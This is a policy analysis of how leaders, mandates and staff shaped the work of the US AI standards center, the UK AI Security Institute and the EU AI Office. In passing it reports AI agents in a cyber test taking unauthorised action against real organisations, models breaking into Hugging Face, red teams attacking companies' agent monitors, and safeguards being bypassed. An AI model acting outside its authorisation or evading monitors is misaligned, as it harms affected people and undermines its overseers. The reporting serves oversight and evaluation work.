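Z.ai, a company in Beijing, released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. The US center, then called CAISI, published its assessment a month later. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), its staff downloaded the model and ran it on their own servers instead of using Z.ai's service. They reproduced some of the company's published scores to check their setup. A setup mistake could have made the model look weaker than it was. On mathematics tests, for example, leaving out a prompt that Z.ai had written lowered the scores by 5 to 10 per cent.

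The center combined results from many tests with a method from psychometrics, the field that designs exams and measures mental abilities. CAISI set out the formula in its May evaluation of another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Here p is the probability that a model solves a task, θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. The method estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from a table of which models solved which tasks, as an exam board might do for students and questions. On the scale in the GLM-5.2 assessment, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model has an even chance of solving a task, a model 400 points above it has odds of ten to one, or a chance of about 91 per cent.

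By this measure GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, and about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, it scored 21 per cent of the available points, compared with 57 per cent for Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but none of ten requests to develop an attack step by step. It also answered more of the sensitive biological questions than American models did.

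The center's biology test records whether a model answers and in how much detail, but not whether the answer is correct, so a confident wrong answer would count as dangerous. Biologists could check the answers, and the center has advertised for one to lead this kind of evaluation. Security researchers, software engineers and people who understand exam statistics could do most of the other work. None of the work obviously required legal or ethical expertise.

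The British institute studied GLM-5.2 too, but its published comparison covered only hacking. The American center has far fewer staff, yet it also covered software, science, mathematics, safeguards and the risk that hidden instructions in an email or document might hijack the model. This difference fits the two bodies' instructions better than their size, because the US government has told the center to assess foreign adversaries' systems in general.

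Earlier American assessments also measured political bias. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. In December CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 per cent of the party's talking points when questioned in Chinese, but only 7 per cent in English. Staff who tested only in English would have missed most of the censorship.

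Experts on Chinese politics may have come from elsewhere in government. Pakistan Today's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models* (2025) described a standard set of Chinese and English questions that the State and Commerce Departments were using for similar tests. The 2026 assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 had no section on censorship, although "malign foreign influence" is still on the center's task list. Neither report gives a reason for the omission. The center may have lost the people who could do this work, or its managers may have decided that further tests would add little.

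### A joint test in ten languages

Most tests of a model's safeguards are in English, but people use models in many other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise in which Singapore's institute led a group from Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya and South Korea. The group tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu. The questions covered privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and "jailbreaks", which are attempts to get a model to break its safety rules.

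The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts using people and machines, and native speakers checked the translations. Singapore then ran the models, and another language model judged the answers. Each institute reviewed the verdicts for one to three languages and recorded its reasons where it disagreed.

Safeguards usually performed slightly worse outside English, though within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English results. Native speakers noticed problems that a score could hide. In Malay and Cantonese, for instance, the models mixed in words from similar languages. In several other languages, they began with a warning but then gave part of the harmful instructions. Refusals in Japanese, Korean, French and Farsi tended to be indirect, which Vij and colleagues attribute to politeness. An engineer who learned to recognise refusals from blunt English examples could easily misclassify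 these.

Vij and colleagues found literal translation inadequate because English names in a translated question could make the test less realistic. They recommend rewriting prompts for each culture. They acknowledge that most languages had few reviewers and that the main results came from a single run, so small differences between languages may not mean much.

The report also gives direct evidence that the institutes' expertise affected which tests they chose. Vij and colleagues explain that the languages represented a range of resources and that the institutes had people with "native fluency and linguistic expertise" in them. A language that nobody in the network spoke would have been much harder to include, even if many people used it. Elsewhere, the link between skills and subjects usually has to be inferred.

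### Harms in use or severe risks

Critics argue that bodies dominated by engineers overlook harms that appear only when people use AI. A model can pass every test of ability and still disadvantage some of the patients or job applicants it helps make decisions about. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) cites a health algorithm that referred too few Black patients for care, a problem researchers discovered by studying the system in use. A social scientist might look for the affected group, a lawyer could identify when unequal treatment breaks the law, and an ethicist could question who decides which errors are acceptable.

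Silva and Oduro also studied the research field that supplies many of the institutes' recruits. They used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. AI safety grew from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of papers and overtook AI ethics. Only 11 per cent of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 per cent of the ethics papers. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. Most of the safety papers (94 per cent) relied on automated measurements.

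The contrast is partly circular because Silva and Oduro defined ethics research as work on harms to people and groups, such as discrimination, and safety research as work on misalignment, misuse and catastrophic risk. A paper about a racist chatbot would normally count as ethics, so it could not raise the safety total. The classification also used only titles and abstracts, so it may have missed discussions of race later in a paper. The finding about methods is more useful for judging staffing. The UK institute's misuse group looks for people who have published at major machine learning conferences, and they have probably had more practice with automated scores than with interviews or field studies.

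AI companies don't seem to be filling the gap. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that corporate researchers consistently gave low priority to risks after deployment. Silva and Oduro add that most leading developers' safety frameworks don't specify a level of discrimination that would require action, with NVIDIA and Cohere as exceptions.

Recent work by the UK's AI Security Institute addresses part of this criticism. Besides its persuasion experiments, the institute has studied chatbots as a source of information for voters, measured productivity at common workplace tasks, and analysed 177,000 tools for AI agents to learn what people use them for. It has also worked on fraud and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. In April 2025 it announced 20 grants for making society more resilient to AI. Its staff have also applied social scientists' concerns to AI testing,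 by helping to review 445 tests of language models. The review found that popular tests often failed to measure what they were supposed to.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) claims more broadly that the change from "safety" to "security" in the British institute's name removed civil society's concerns from its scope. Eight posts after the change dealt with influence, work, crime or everyday use, which partly contradicts this claim, but none dealt mainly with discrimination. The criticism that social science is missing therefore applies better to the US center than to the British institute, while the criticism about rights applies to both.

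A government body with limited money and staff may do more good by concentrating on severe risks, because others can't easily do that work. A university can test a released chatbot for bias, but it cannot easily work with intelligence agencies on biological weapons or examine an unreleased model for hacking skills. Some researchers also think catastrophic risks matter more in themselves. Silva and Oduro quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, as calling the possible replacement of humans by smarter machines a greater threat than bias and discrimination.

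The division of labour works only if another public body has the authority and staff to test for discrimination. Universities can't see how a model performs inside a benefits office unless someone gives them access. The AI Security Institute says its priorities may change with evidence on both the severity and the prevalence of risks. Severity may favour work on pathogens, but the institute also has a reason to look at discrimination, because a common harm can affect more people than a rare one.

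Even a body that concentrated on severe risks would need social scientists. The British institute treats manipulation of people as one of the most serious dangers, and measuring it takes more than hacking skills. The disagreement is more about which harms deserve scarce staff time than about whether engineers can do without other professions.

### Irving's account of how research reached policy

In *Reflections on AISI*, written shortly before he left the British institute, Irving recalls meetings where experts in machine learning, law, policy and the civil service discussed how the government should engage with AI. These meetings were among his favourite experiences there. He also describes technical staff helping to write policy. Within days of arriving, he worked on the wording of the Seoul Commitments, a set of safety promises by AI companies, to make sure the technical details were correct.

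A machine learning researcher can tell a civil servant that a promise refers to something nobody can measure, and the civil servant can tell the researcher which wording governments will sign. Irving cites the Mythos results as a more recent example of research that the British and other governments took up widely, and says he has often seen technical work inform important decisions. Most of these cases happened in private, so outsiders cannot check whether the work changed the decisions.

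He writes more about how officials used research than about how the institute chose it. For example, he describes lawyers at meetings about the government's approach to AI, but not a lawyer proposing a test. This essay, like his earlier one on joining the institute, is partly a recruitment pitch. Someone whose proposal the institute had rejected might describe the same meetings differently.

Irving is more specific about how the type of risk changes the work. Companies already have safeguards against people who want help with biological weapons, so the institute's staff can try to break those safeguards. When its researchers began to study how to contain a misbehaving model, no developer had defences of this kind, so one group had to simulate them while another attacked them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since installed monitors, and by July 2026 an institute red team was testing monitors at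 AI companies. In these cases, both the staff's training and the defences available to test affected the research.

### Why matching topics and teams proves little

The American center's focus on Chinese models comes from its instructions rather than from its technical staff. NIST says President Trump's AI Action Plan directed the center to publish evaluations of advanced Chinese models. The center's March 2026 priorities, as listed by NIST, included tracking competition with China and protecting American AI from adversaries. A center full of economists would have received the same order and still studied China, though it might have looked more closely at subsidies and market share.

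Accidents can also determine what a body studies. Between late July and late September 2026, the British institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In October it published an investigation into why one of the models, Mythos 5, had done this. Both reports count as alignment research, but the incident prompted them, and any evaluation body would have had to investigate it.

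Irving's work on safety cases is the most plausible British example of a specialist influencing the agenda. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Irving joined the institute in April 2024, helped set up a safety case team soon afterwards, and initially spent about 80 per cent of his advisory time on it. The institute published its plans for the subject that August, a template in November and more papers in February 2025. This timing is consistent with Irving bringing the subject to the institute, but the institute may have recruited him because it already wanted this work. It later split the team into several others, and it last used the "Safety Cases" label on a post in February 2025. Irving stayed for more than another year, so his presence alone cannot explain why the label came and went.

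## What changed when leaders and mandates changed

The UK institute and the US center have both changed leaders, names and mandates since 2024. Comparing what each body published before and after a change can help identify that change's effect, but only if nothing else changed at the same time. If a new director arrives in the same month as a new mandate, counting more publications won't separate their effects.

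Publication delays can also lead readers to credit work to the wrong leader. In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute published its first comparison of open-weight and closed models' hacking skills. Adam Beaumont, a former GCHQ official, was in charge at the time, but the testing probably began under his predecessor, because the institute had already run internal tests on open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

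The effects of people and instructions are easier to separate when only one of them changes, such as when a specialist stays in post under new instructions or a new director inherits the old ones. The British and American bodies face the same new models, so if only one of them turns to a new subject, the technology is unlikely to be the reason.

### Christiano and the first American renaming

In April 2024, the Commerce Department appointed Paul Christiano head of AI safety at its new institute. A month earlier, VentureBeat had reported, citing anonymous sources, that some NIST staff were threatening to resign if he got the job. They objected to his links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and with longtermism, the view that protecting the distant future is a moral priority. Many adherents of both regard an AI catastrophe as one of the world's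 worst dangers. The staff feared these ties would compromise the institute's objectivity, so their complaint was more about his outlook than his technical skill.

The institute's early output leaned towards severe risks. NIST lists a pre-deployment test with the British institute and draft guidelines on misuse. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes experts from across government, including the defense and energy departments, who test models for threats to national security. But the Commerce Department had already assigned Christiano to test for such threats when it announced his appointment. It wanted this work and hired someone who could do it, so the early record can't show what his beliefs added.

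The change of government in 2025 is a better test because Christiano stayed. Transformer's July 2026 article on the center still identified him as head of AI safety, more than a year after the institute was renamed.

In May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* described an early press release that gave the renamed body largely the same responsibilities as before, including international work. The institute had narrowly avoided major cuts earlier that year. When Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced the change in June, the new name was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, without the word "safety". *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes his explanation that censorship and regulation had long been carried out under the guise of national security, and that "Innovators will no longer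 be limited by these standards." The institute had no power to limit anyone under its old name, so this was more a change of attitude towards companies than a loss of powers.

The center's published work changed soon afterwards. Under President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, the center had to evaluate advanced Chinese models, and it published its first report on DeepSeek that September. In November, CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot released that month. NIST's list includes no report from after the renaming that is devoted to a single American model, but the list is incomplete, and the reports on Chinese models often include American models for comparison.

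Other work continued, including that of the national security taskforce, which was still expanding in May 2026. The center also wrote guidance on how to test language models, and CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on one draft until 31 March 2026. The draft is meant to make test results valid and easy for others to reproduce. Professional testers are more likely than politicians to have chosen this subject, so staff expertise may have mattered more here.

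The center's orders best explain why it turned towards China. They specifically covered that subject, the first report followed within about two months, and Christiano was still head of AI safety. The British institute, which had no such orders, published far less about Chinese models over a similar period. Christiano may have influenced how the center tested Chinese models, but his presence did not keep its public reports focused mainly on American ones.

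### Burns, Fall and Raman

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct the center, but he lost the job within days. MeriTalk, citing The Washington Post, reported that the department asked him to resign after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic. Mitchell's sources instead said that Burns was still going through the hiring process when the department selected someone else. A Commerce official thanked him for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to "move in a different direction".

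The two accounts disagree on whether Burns ever properly held the post, but his former employer, Anthropic, was clearly a problem for the administration. The company had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, had declared it a supply-chain risk. But the National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos Preview at the time, so not all of the government was hostile to the company.

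The administration's quarrel with Anthropic explains Burns's removal better than a concern about conflicts of interest does. Such a concern could also have justified removing him, since he would have had to assess the models of his recent employer and its competitors. But the administration doesn't seem to have had a general rule against former company employees. The center's head of AI safety had once led alignment work at OpenAI, and in July Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, would tell Congress that he wanted more people from industry to spend a few years at the center. Burns's removal is therefore the clearest case of politics affecting an appointment, but it isn't evidence about output, because he left before he could have changed any.

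Burns had worked on AI inside two leading companies, but his replacement, Chris Fall, had mostly managed other people's research. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) lists Fall's posts at the Office of Naval Research, the White House science office and the Department of Energy, where he ran the Office of Science. He then spent three years as a vice president at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government, before becoming an adviser at the Commerce Department.

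Fall served for three months. The Commerce Department confirmed his resignation to Axios on 20 July, and an official said his appointment was always meant to be temporary (*Trump AI security agency head resigns*). That may be true, but the department's April statement, as quoted by Mitchell, called him "the next Director" and mentioned no time limit. The department expected to name a successor within weeks, but the center still had no permanent director when the Associated Press wrote about it on 8 November.

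Arvind Raman, the acting head, is a former dean of engineering at Purdue University. He became director of NIST on 30 June 2026, less than three weeks before Fall's departure was confirmed, and has run both the agency and the center since then. A head with so little time might leave more decisions to the technical staff, or to officials elsewhere who take an interest in the center.

These changes at the top had little visible effect on what the center published. It completed its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 8 July and released it on 17 July, three days before the news of Fall's resignation. Its joint assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, came out on 23 July, three days after the news. Both compared models' abilities using a statistical approach the center had used before the summer. The work for both reports must have started under Fall, so they are better evidence about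 his leadership than about Raman's. But the center's next model assessment, in September, was again about a Chinese model's hacking skills.

The center's most important change under Fall was probably its new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in early May. Outsiders can't connect the agreements to his expertise. He had been in the job for about two weeks, and agreements with three large companies usually take longer than that to negotiate. Axios linked them to a change of policy in the White House, which had previously favoured rapid innovation with few constraints. That change is a likelier cause than the new director.

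### What the US center stopped publishing

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. A week later The Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the order. The officials were worried that criminals or hostile states could use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the Journal's reporting. The center was expected to keep evaluating models internally and working with other agencies.

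On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios about these reports and linked the pause to the new order. According to *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), the order assigned the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA to create a "classified benchmarking process" for models' hacking skills, and let the NSA's director decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. Budd accepted the need to protect secrets but argued that the center's public work on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He asked the White House to allow publication where possible.

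In November the Associated Press, in its story carried by ABC News, reported that the center "has stopped publishing its research". That description is too broad, as the dates show:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs the executive order |
| 9 June | The Wall Street Journal reports the pause in public reports on models |
| 26 June | Budd asks for publication to resume |
| 17 July | The center publishes its assessment of GLM-5.2 |
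| 23 July | The center and the UK institute publish their joint assessment of Kimi K3 |
| 12 August | They update it |
| 17 September | The center publishes its assessment of GLM-5.3 |
| 16 October | The center, NSA and CISA publish guidance on incidents involving AI agents |
| After the October guidance | The center publishes draft guidance on measuring "uplift", open for comment until 22 February 2027 |
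| 8 November | The Associated Press reports that the center has stopped publishing research |

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's analysis of that model, gives the date of the GLM-5.3 assessment. NIST's list gives no date for the draft on uplift (how much AI improves what people can do). But the list runs from newest to oldest and the draft is above the October guidance, which suggests the draft came out later. It may have come out before or after the Associated Press story.

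The center therefore kept publishing both assessments of Chinese models and general guidance. By 8 November, it had gone just over seven weeks without publishing a new model assessment. That gap isn't long enough to show that the assessments had ended, because the previous one, between late July and mid-September, lasted eight weeks.

NIST's list shows no reports devoted to individual American models since before the renaming in June 2025, a year before the reported order to pause. The order may have blocked later reports, but there is no public record of one that was ready. The joint Kimi K3 assessment did include some results for American models. For comparison, UK AISI and CAISI tested American closed models with their safeguards switched off and published the best ones' average progress through a simulated cyberattack.

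The government publicises the weaknesses of Chinese products and says little about American ones. This may serve a political purpose, but an official with no interest in helping American companies might make much the same choices about what to publish. Anyone can download and test an open-weight Chinese model, so a public report reveals little that a competent attacker couldn't discover. A report on an unreleased American model could expose a company's secrets or show attackers what the model can do before anyone has prepared for it.

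Whatever the motive, orders explain the pause much better than expertise does. The center's technical staff was the same in the weeks before and after 9 June, as far as is publicly known, and Fall was its director throughout. It is less clear why the reports on Chinese models reappeared. The GLM-5.2 assessment came three weeks after Budd's letter, so his request may have prompted it. Or the pause may have covered only American models from the start.

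The October guidance shows how instructions, events and expertise can combine. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for companies whose agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take. It advises the companies to monitor their agents, keep evidence, shut down unwanted activity, tell the government and share information publicly. The document builds on NIST's existing cybersecurity framework, as might be expected from three bodies with many security specialists. But OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July, and other incidents had followed, so a center with a different mix of staff would probably have had to address the subject too.

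The center probably took its third name around the end of September 2026. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), the agency's old topic page on AI under a new title, was last modified on 30 September, and Reuters was calling the center CAISSI by 12 October. The renaming changed the vocabulary of the October guidance, which uses "SI agents" where earlier documents had "AI agents", but there is no sign that it changed the center's priorities. The center has had three names in under three years, so a search for only one of them will miss part of its record.

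### The move towards the White House

On 12 October Reuters relayed a report from the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department and wanted the center's leaders closer to where the government made decisions about AI. The informal reporting line to the White House that the Associated Press described in November may be a later stage of the same plan.

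The arrangement seems to predate both stories. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center about six months before the October report, which would have been around April, when Burns lost his job and Fall replaced him. If both this account and The Wall Street Journal's are right, Cairncross was already helping to manage the center when he told it to stop publishing reports, and the October plan would have made an existing relationship closer.

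Critics worry that political officials could alter or withhold findings to please technology companies. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told the Associated Press that she wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to make such decisions. Even if nobody rewrites a report, staff who expect a hostile reaction may choose a safer subject or describe a worrying result more gently.

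Defenders of the move argue that a small division inside a standards agency has little influence, and that being closer to the president could bring it prominence and perhaps money. Kratsios told Congress in July that the center would benefit from more resources, FedScoop reported. But in November the Associated Press still gave its budget as $10 million a year, so the hoped-for money had not yet come. Influence is harder to measure. The center has a part in the government's plans for testing models before release, but the June order gave the main cyber benchmarking work to others. Some officials thought that work duplicated what the center already did.

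One published result gives a limited check on whether White House involvement distorted the center's findings. On shorter cyber tasks, the British institute, which answers to a different government, agreed with CAISI that GLM-5.2 was about level with Claude Opus 4.6. On longer simulated attacks, the institute put the Chinese model slightly lower, level with Opus 4.5. An American official trying to belittle a Chinese competitor would have wanted a lower score, and the center did not report one. This is reassuring about one Chinese model, but it doesn't show whether the center would publish a bad result for an American company with White House connections.

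Companies' behavior doesn't fully match the critics' account either. OpenAI called for a stronger center shortly before the pause and later asked policymakers to increase the center's funding. A company that wanted no scrutiny would be unlikely to do this, though it could want a capable government tester that doesn't publish its findings. Gizmodo reports that the executive order was a victory for Cairncross and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, in an argument over who should review the most powerful models. Rivalry between departments could explain as much of the reorganisation as deference to industry does.

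Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, wants to write the center into law as a permanent part of NIST, according to MeriTalk. A law could make it harder for officials to change the center's reporting line by invitation, and Congress could also require the center to publish its findings. Without that requirement, officials could still order a permanent center to keep its findings secret.

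### Britain's change of name

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that the institute "will not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech" and would study serious security-related risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

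Kyle (2025) described the change differently in *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament from the same day, which said the new name reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". If that was right, the institute's output should have been much the same before and after the change.

The institute's early work partly contradicts Kyle. Its February 2024 account of how it evaluated models included a case study on bias. Bias was one subject among several, so Kyle could fairly say that the institute's work didn't centre on it. Since the renaming, the subject has almost vanished from the institute's publications. None of its blog posts between the end of September 2025 and late October 2026 dealt mainly with bias. But the drop was from a low level, and a single case study is weak evidence of what the institute would have done without the letter.

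Freedom of speech is a stranger item on the list, because there is little sign that the institute ever worked on it. Kyle may have wanted to reassure people who suspected that AI safety was a cover for censorship, an accusation Lutnick made openly four months later when he renamed the American institute. If so, Kyle mentioned the subject for political reasons, but the institute apparently had no work on it to drop.

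The letter also added work. Kyle launched a team on criminal misuse that would cooperate with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, and the institute has since worked on fraud and AI-generated images of child abuse. He also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". Its internal tests of open-weight models covered releases from that year, though the public comparison did not appear until 2026. Kyle's instructions came before the work and named its subject, which is good evidence that they mattered. The evidence would be stronger with a record of what the institute had planned before February 2025, because its staff may have suggested some of these tasks to Kyle.

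The institute kept several of its older interests after it was renamed. Kyle warned Onwurah that risks might come from the models as well as from people who misuse them, and alignment and control later became the largest specific subject on the institute's blog. In April 2025, two months after the renaming, the institute announced its grants for making society more resilient to AI. Its large experiments on political persuasion came out that summer, although the work may have begun under the old name. The institute's work therefore narrowed less than the word "security" suggests, and the clearest losses were the subjects that Kyle had expressly ruled out.

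Kyle defended this narrowing by saying that other parts of his department were dealing with bias. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which funds ways to reduce discrimination by AI, and the department's work on AI assurance, meaning checks that organisations adopt AI responsibly. When he wrote this, one minister was responsible for both the institute and this other work, and could in principle notice a subject that none of it covered. The government has since broken up the department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, so the institute and the work on bias may no longer come under the same minister.

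### A GCHQ official takes over

The UK institute's next change of leader was less dramatic than the American ones. In autumn 2025, Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that Adam Beaumont had replaced the founding director, Oliver Ilott. The government had promoted Ilott to interim director general for AI in the institute's parent department, where he could still influence the institute. According to the article, Beaumont's appointment would cement the institute's focus on national security and probably strengthen its ties with the intelligence agencies.

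Any change in the institute's output in the autumn after Beaumont's appointment could have had several causes, so it is hard to tell whether his background in intelligence affected it. The security mandate was already about seven months old when he took over, but other things had changed more recently. Leung had become the prime minister's AI adviser in August and no longer worked only for the institute. A government reshuffle had replaced Kyle with Liz Kendall and given responsibility for the institute to a new minister, Kanishka Narayan. Britain and the United States had also just agreed that their institutes would work together on measuring AI and exchange staff.

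The institute made no obvious public turn towards security subjects. Most of the blog posts counted date from Beaumont's time, and posts on alignment, control and autonomy outnumber those on hacking, chemistry and biology combined. But the count starts weeks after he arrived, so it provides no baseline from Ilott's period. A proper check would apply the same categories to every post since November 2023.

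The institute published important work on hacking under Beaumont, including its April 2026 evaluation of Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had just produced. The model had extraordinary hacking skills, and an institute with a security mandate would have wanted to test it under almost any director. Beaumont's contacts may have helped the results reach the intelligence agencies quickly, or helped the institute interpret them, but a list of publications wouldn't show either effect.

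Orders again explain the institute's public record better than its leader's expertise does. Kyle had set the security priorities before Beaumont's appointment, and choosing a GCHQ official to lead the institute fit them. No public evidence shows that Beaumont owed the job to political loyalty. He had worked in government since 2007, under prime ministers from both main parties, and had run an AI research laboratory. His influence may have been strongest on classified work and on what the institute shared with the security services, which a count of blog posts would not capture.

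## Access to models and movement of staff between companies and government

People at an AI company might be more willing to give an evaluator access to an unreleased model if they used to work together. If so, staffing affects what a body can test, even where ministers decide what it should test. The British and American bodies depend on agreements with companies for access, while the EU AI Office can use the law.

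### British testing by consent

Companies let the UK's AI Security Institute use models before release, and sometimes show it their defences. In November 2025 its staff reported on an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.5, made by the American company Anthropic. By July 2026 the institute's staff were attacking the monitors that AI companies use to watch their own agents. The institute's blog also lists a research agreement with Google DeepMind, a partnership with Microsoft, and voluntary security work with Anthropic and OpenAI.

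Companies do not tell the institute how they train their leading models, according to The New York Times. This limits what testers can learn. If a model refuses to explain how to make a pathogen, they may not know whether the developer kept the dangerous material out of the training data or only taught the model to refuse. An attacker may get around a refusal, but will find it much harder to extract knowledge the model never had.

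The developer usually learns of a weakness before the public does. Xander Davies, who helps run the red team, told the newspaper that his group takes its findings to the company, which tries to fix the problem and reports back. In spring 2026 the team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests. It is less clear how many of these the companies fixed, or whether the fixes lasted, because the institute shares much of its research only with companies and government agencies.

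Ministers have been reluctant to replace this arrangement with a legal one. In July 2025 Kyle, then the technology secretary, was asked in a parliamentary question whether he planned to give the institute statutory powers. His junior minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems at the point of use, and she proposed no new powers for the institute.

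### American agreements and export controls

The US center's agreements are voluntary too, but it belongs to a department that can stop a company from selling a model abroad. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic complied by switching off both models for all customers. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that the government believed someone had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic responded that the flaw was narrow and that models already on the market carried the same risks.

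The Wall Street Journal traced the order to concerns that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, had raised with the White House. If that is right, a complaint from another company led to one of the most drastic steps any AI company took for a government in 2026. There is no public report that the center's testers played a part. The restrictions were temporary, but developers that sign agreements with the center now know that its parent department can order such restrictions.

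In July the news channel CNBC reported that the administration had also begun to choose which companies could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. In *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of the story, a White House official denies that the government approves releases. The administration had by then asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6. The word "voluntary" therefore fairly describes the center's own agreements but not the companies' wider relationship with Washington.

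The center has had access to unreleased models since at least late 2024, when it and the UK institute jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. For some tests, companies have supplied models with the safeguards switched off. It is unclear whether the center learns more than the UK institute about how models are trained. In the US, the NSA's director decides when developers see the classified assessments of their models' hacking skills, whereas in the UK developers learn the results early. Most of the center's recent public reports on particular models concern Chinese ones, so they reveal little about what American companies changed after a test.

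### European powers, mostly unused

The EU's AI Office can fine a company that refuses to give it access to a model. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that the limit for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion. The office's power to evaluate a model extends to its source code, and it can also order a company to withdraw a model from the market.

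The office describes "technical compliance dialogues" as its first tool and keeps its formal powers for cases where these fail, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a publication of the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The office sent its first formal requests for information in August. No fine or recall appears to have followed, and it is too early to identify anything a company changed because of the requests. Models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. The duties apply to models that companies place on the market, so it is uncertain how far they cover a model that a developer offers only to selected American organisations.

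The AI Office can gain inside knowledge of the AI industry without hiring from it. The European Commission has opened a secure channel for people who work with AI providers to report suspected violations, and another for firms that build products on other companies' models. Through these channels, the office could learn about practices its own staff have never seen. The channels will be useful only if people use them and the office has staff who can judge technical complaints.

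| | UK institute | US center | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Companies' consent | Voluntary agreements | Law, since August 2026 |
| What testers can get | Unreleased models, some internal monitors | Unreleased models | Documents, models and source code |
| Main limit | No information on how companies train models | No power of its own to demand a model | May not reach models offered only outside the EU |
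| Who sees results first | Developers and British officials | American officials | The Commission and the company concerned |
| Known changes by companies | Repairs to safeguards | Few public details | None so far |

### Who received Mythos

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it gave the model to a small group of mainly American companies through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix weaknesses in their software first. The UK institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing. It still had access in May, when it reported on a newer version (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

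The European Commission had less success getting Anthropic's Mythos model. A spokesman said in May that it had tried for weeks, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. OpenAI was sharing its own hacking model with the AI Office. Anthropic also declined to meet members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that once the AI Office had its powers in August, it would make sure it got Mythos "if needed", IAPP reported.

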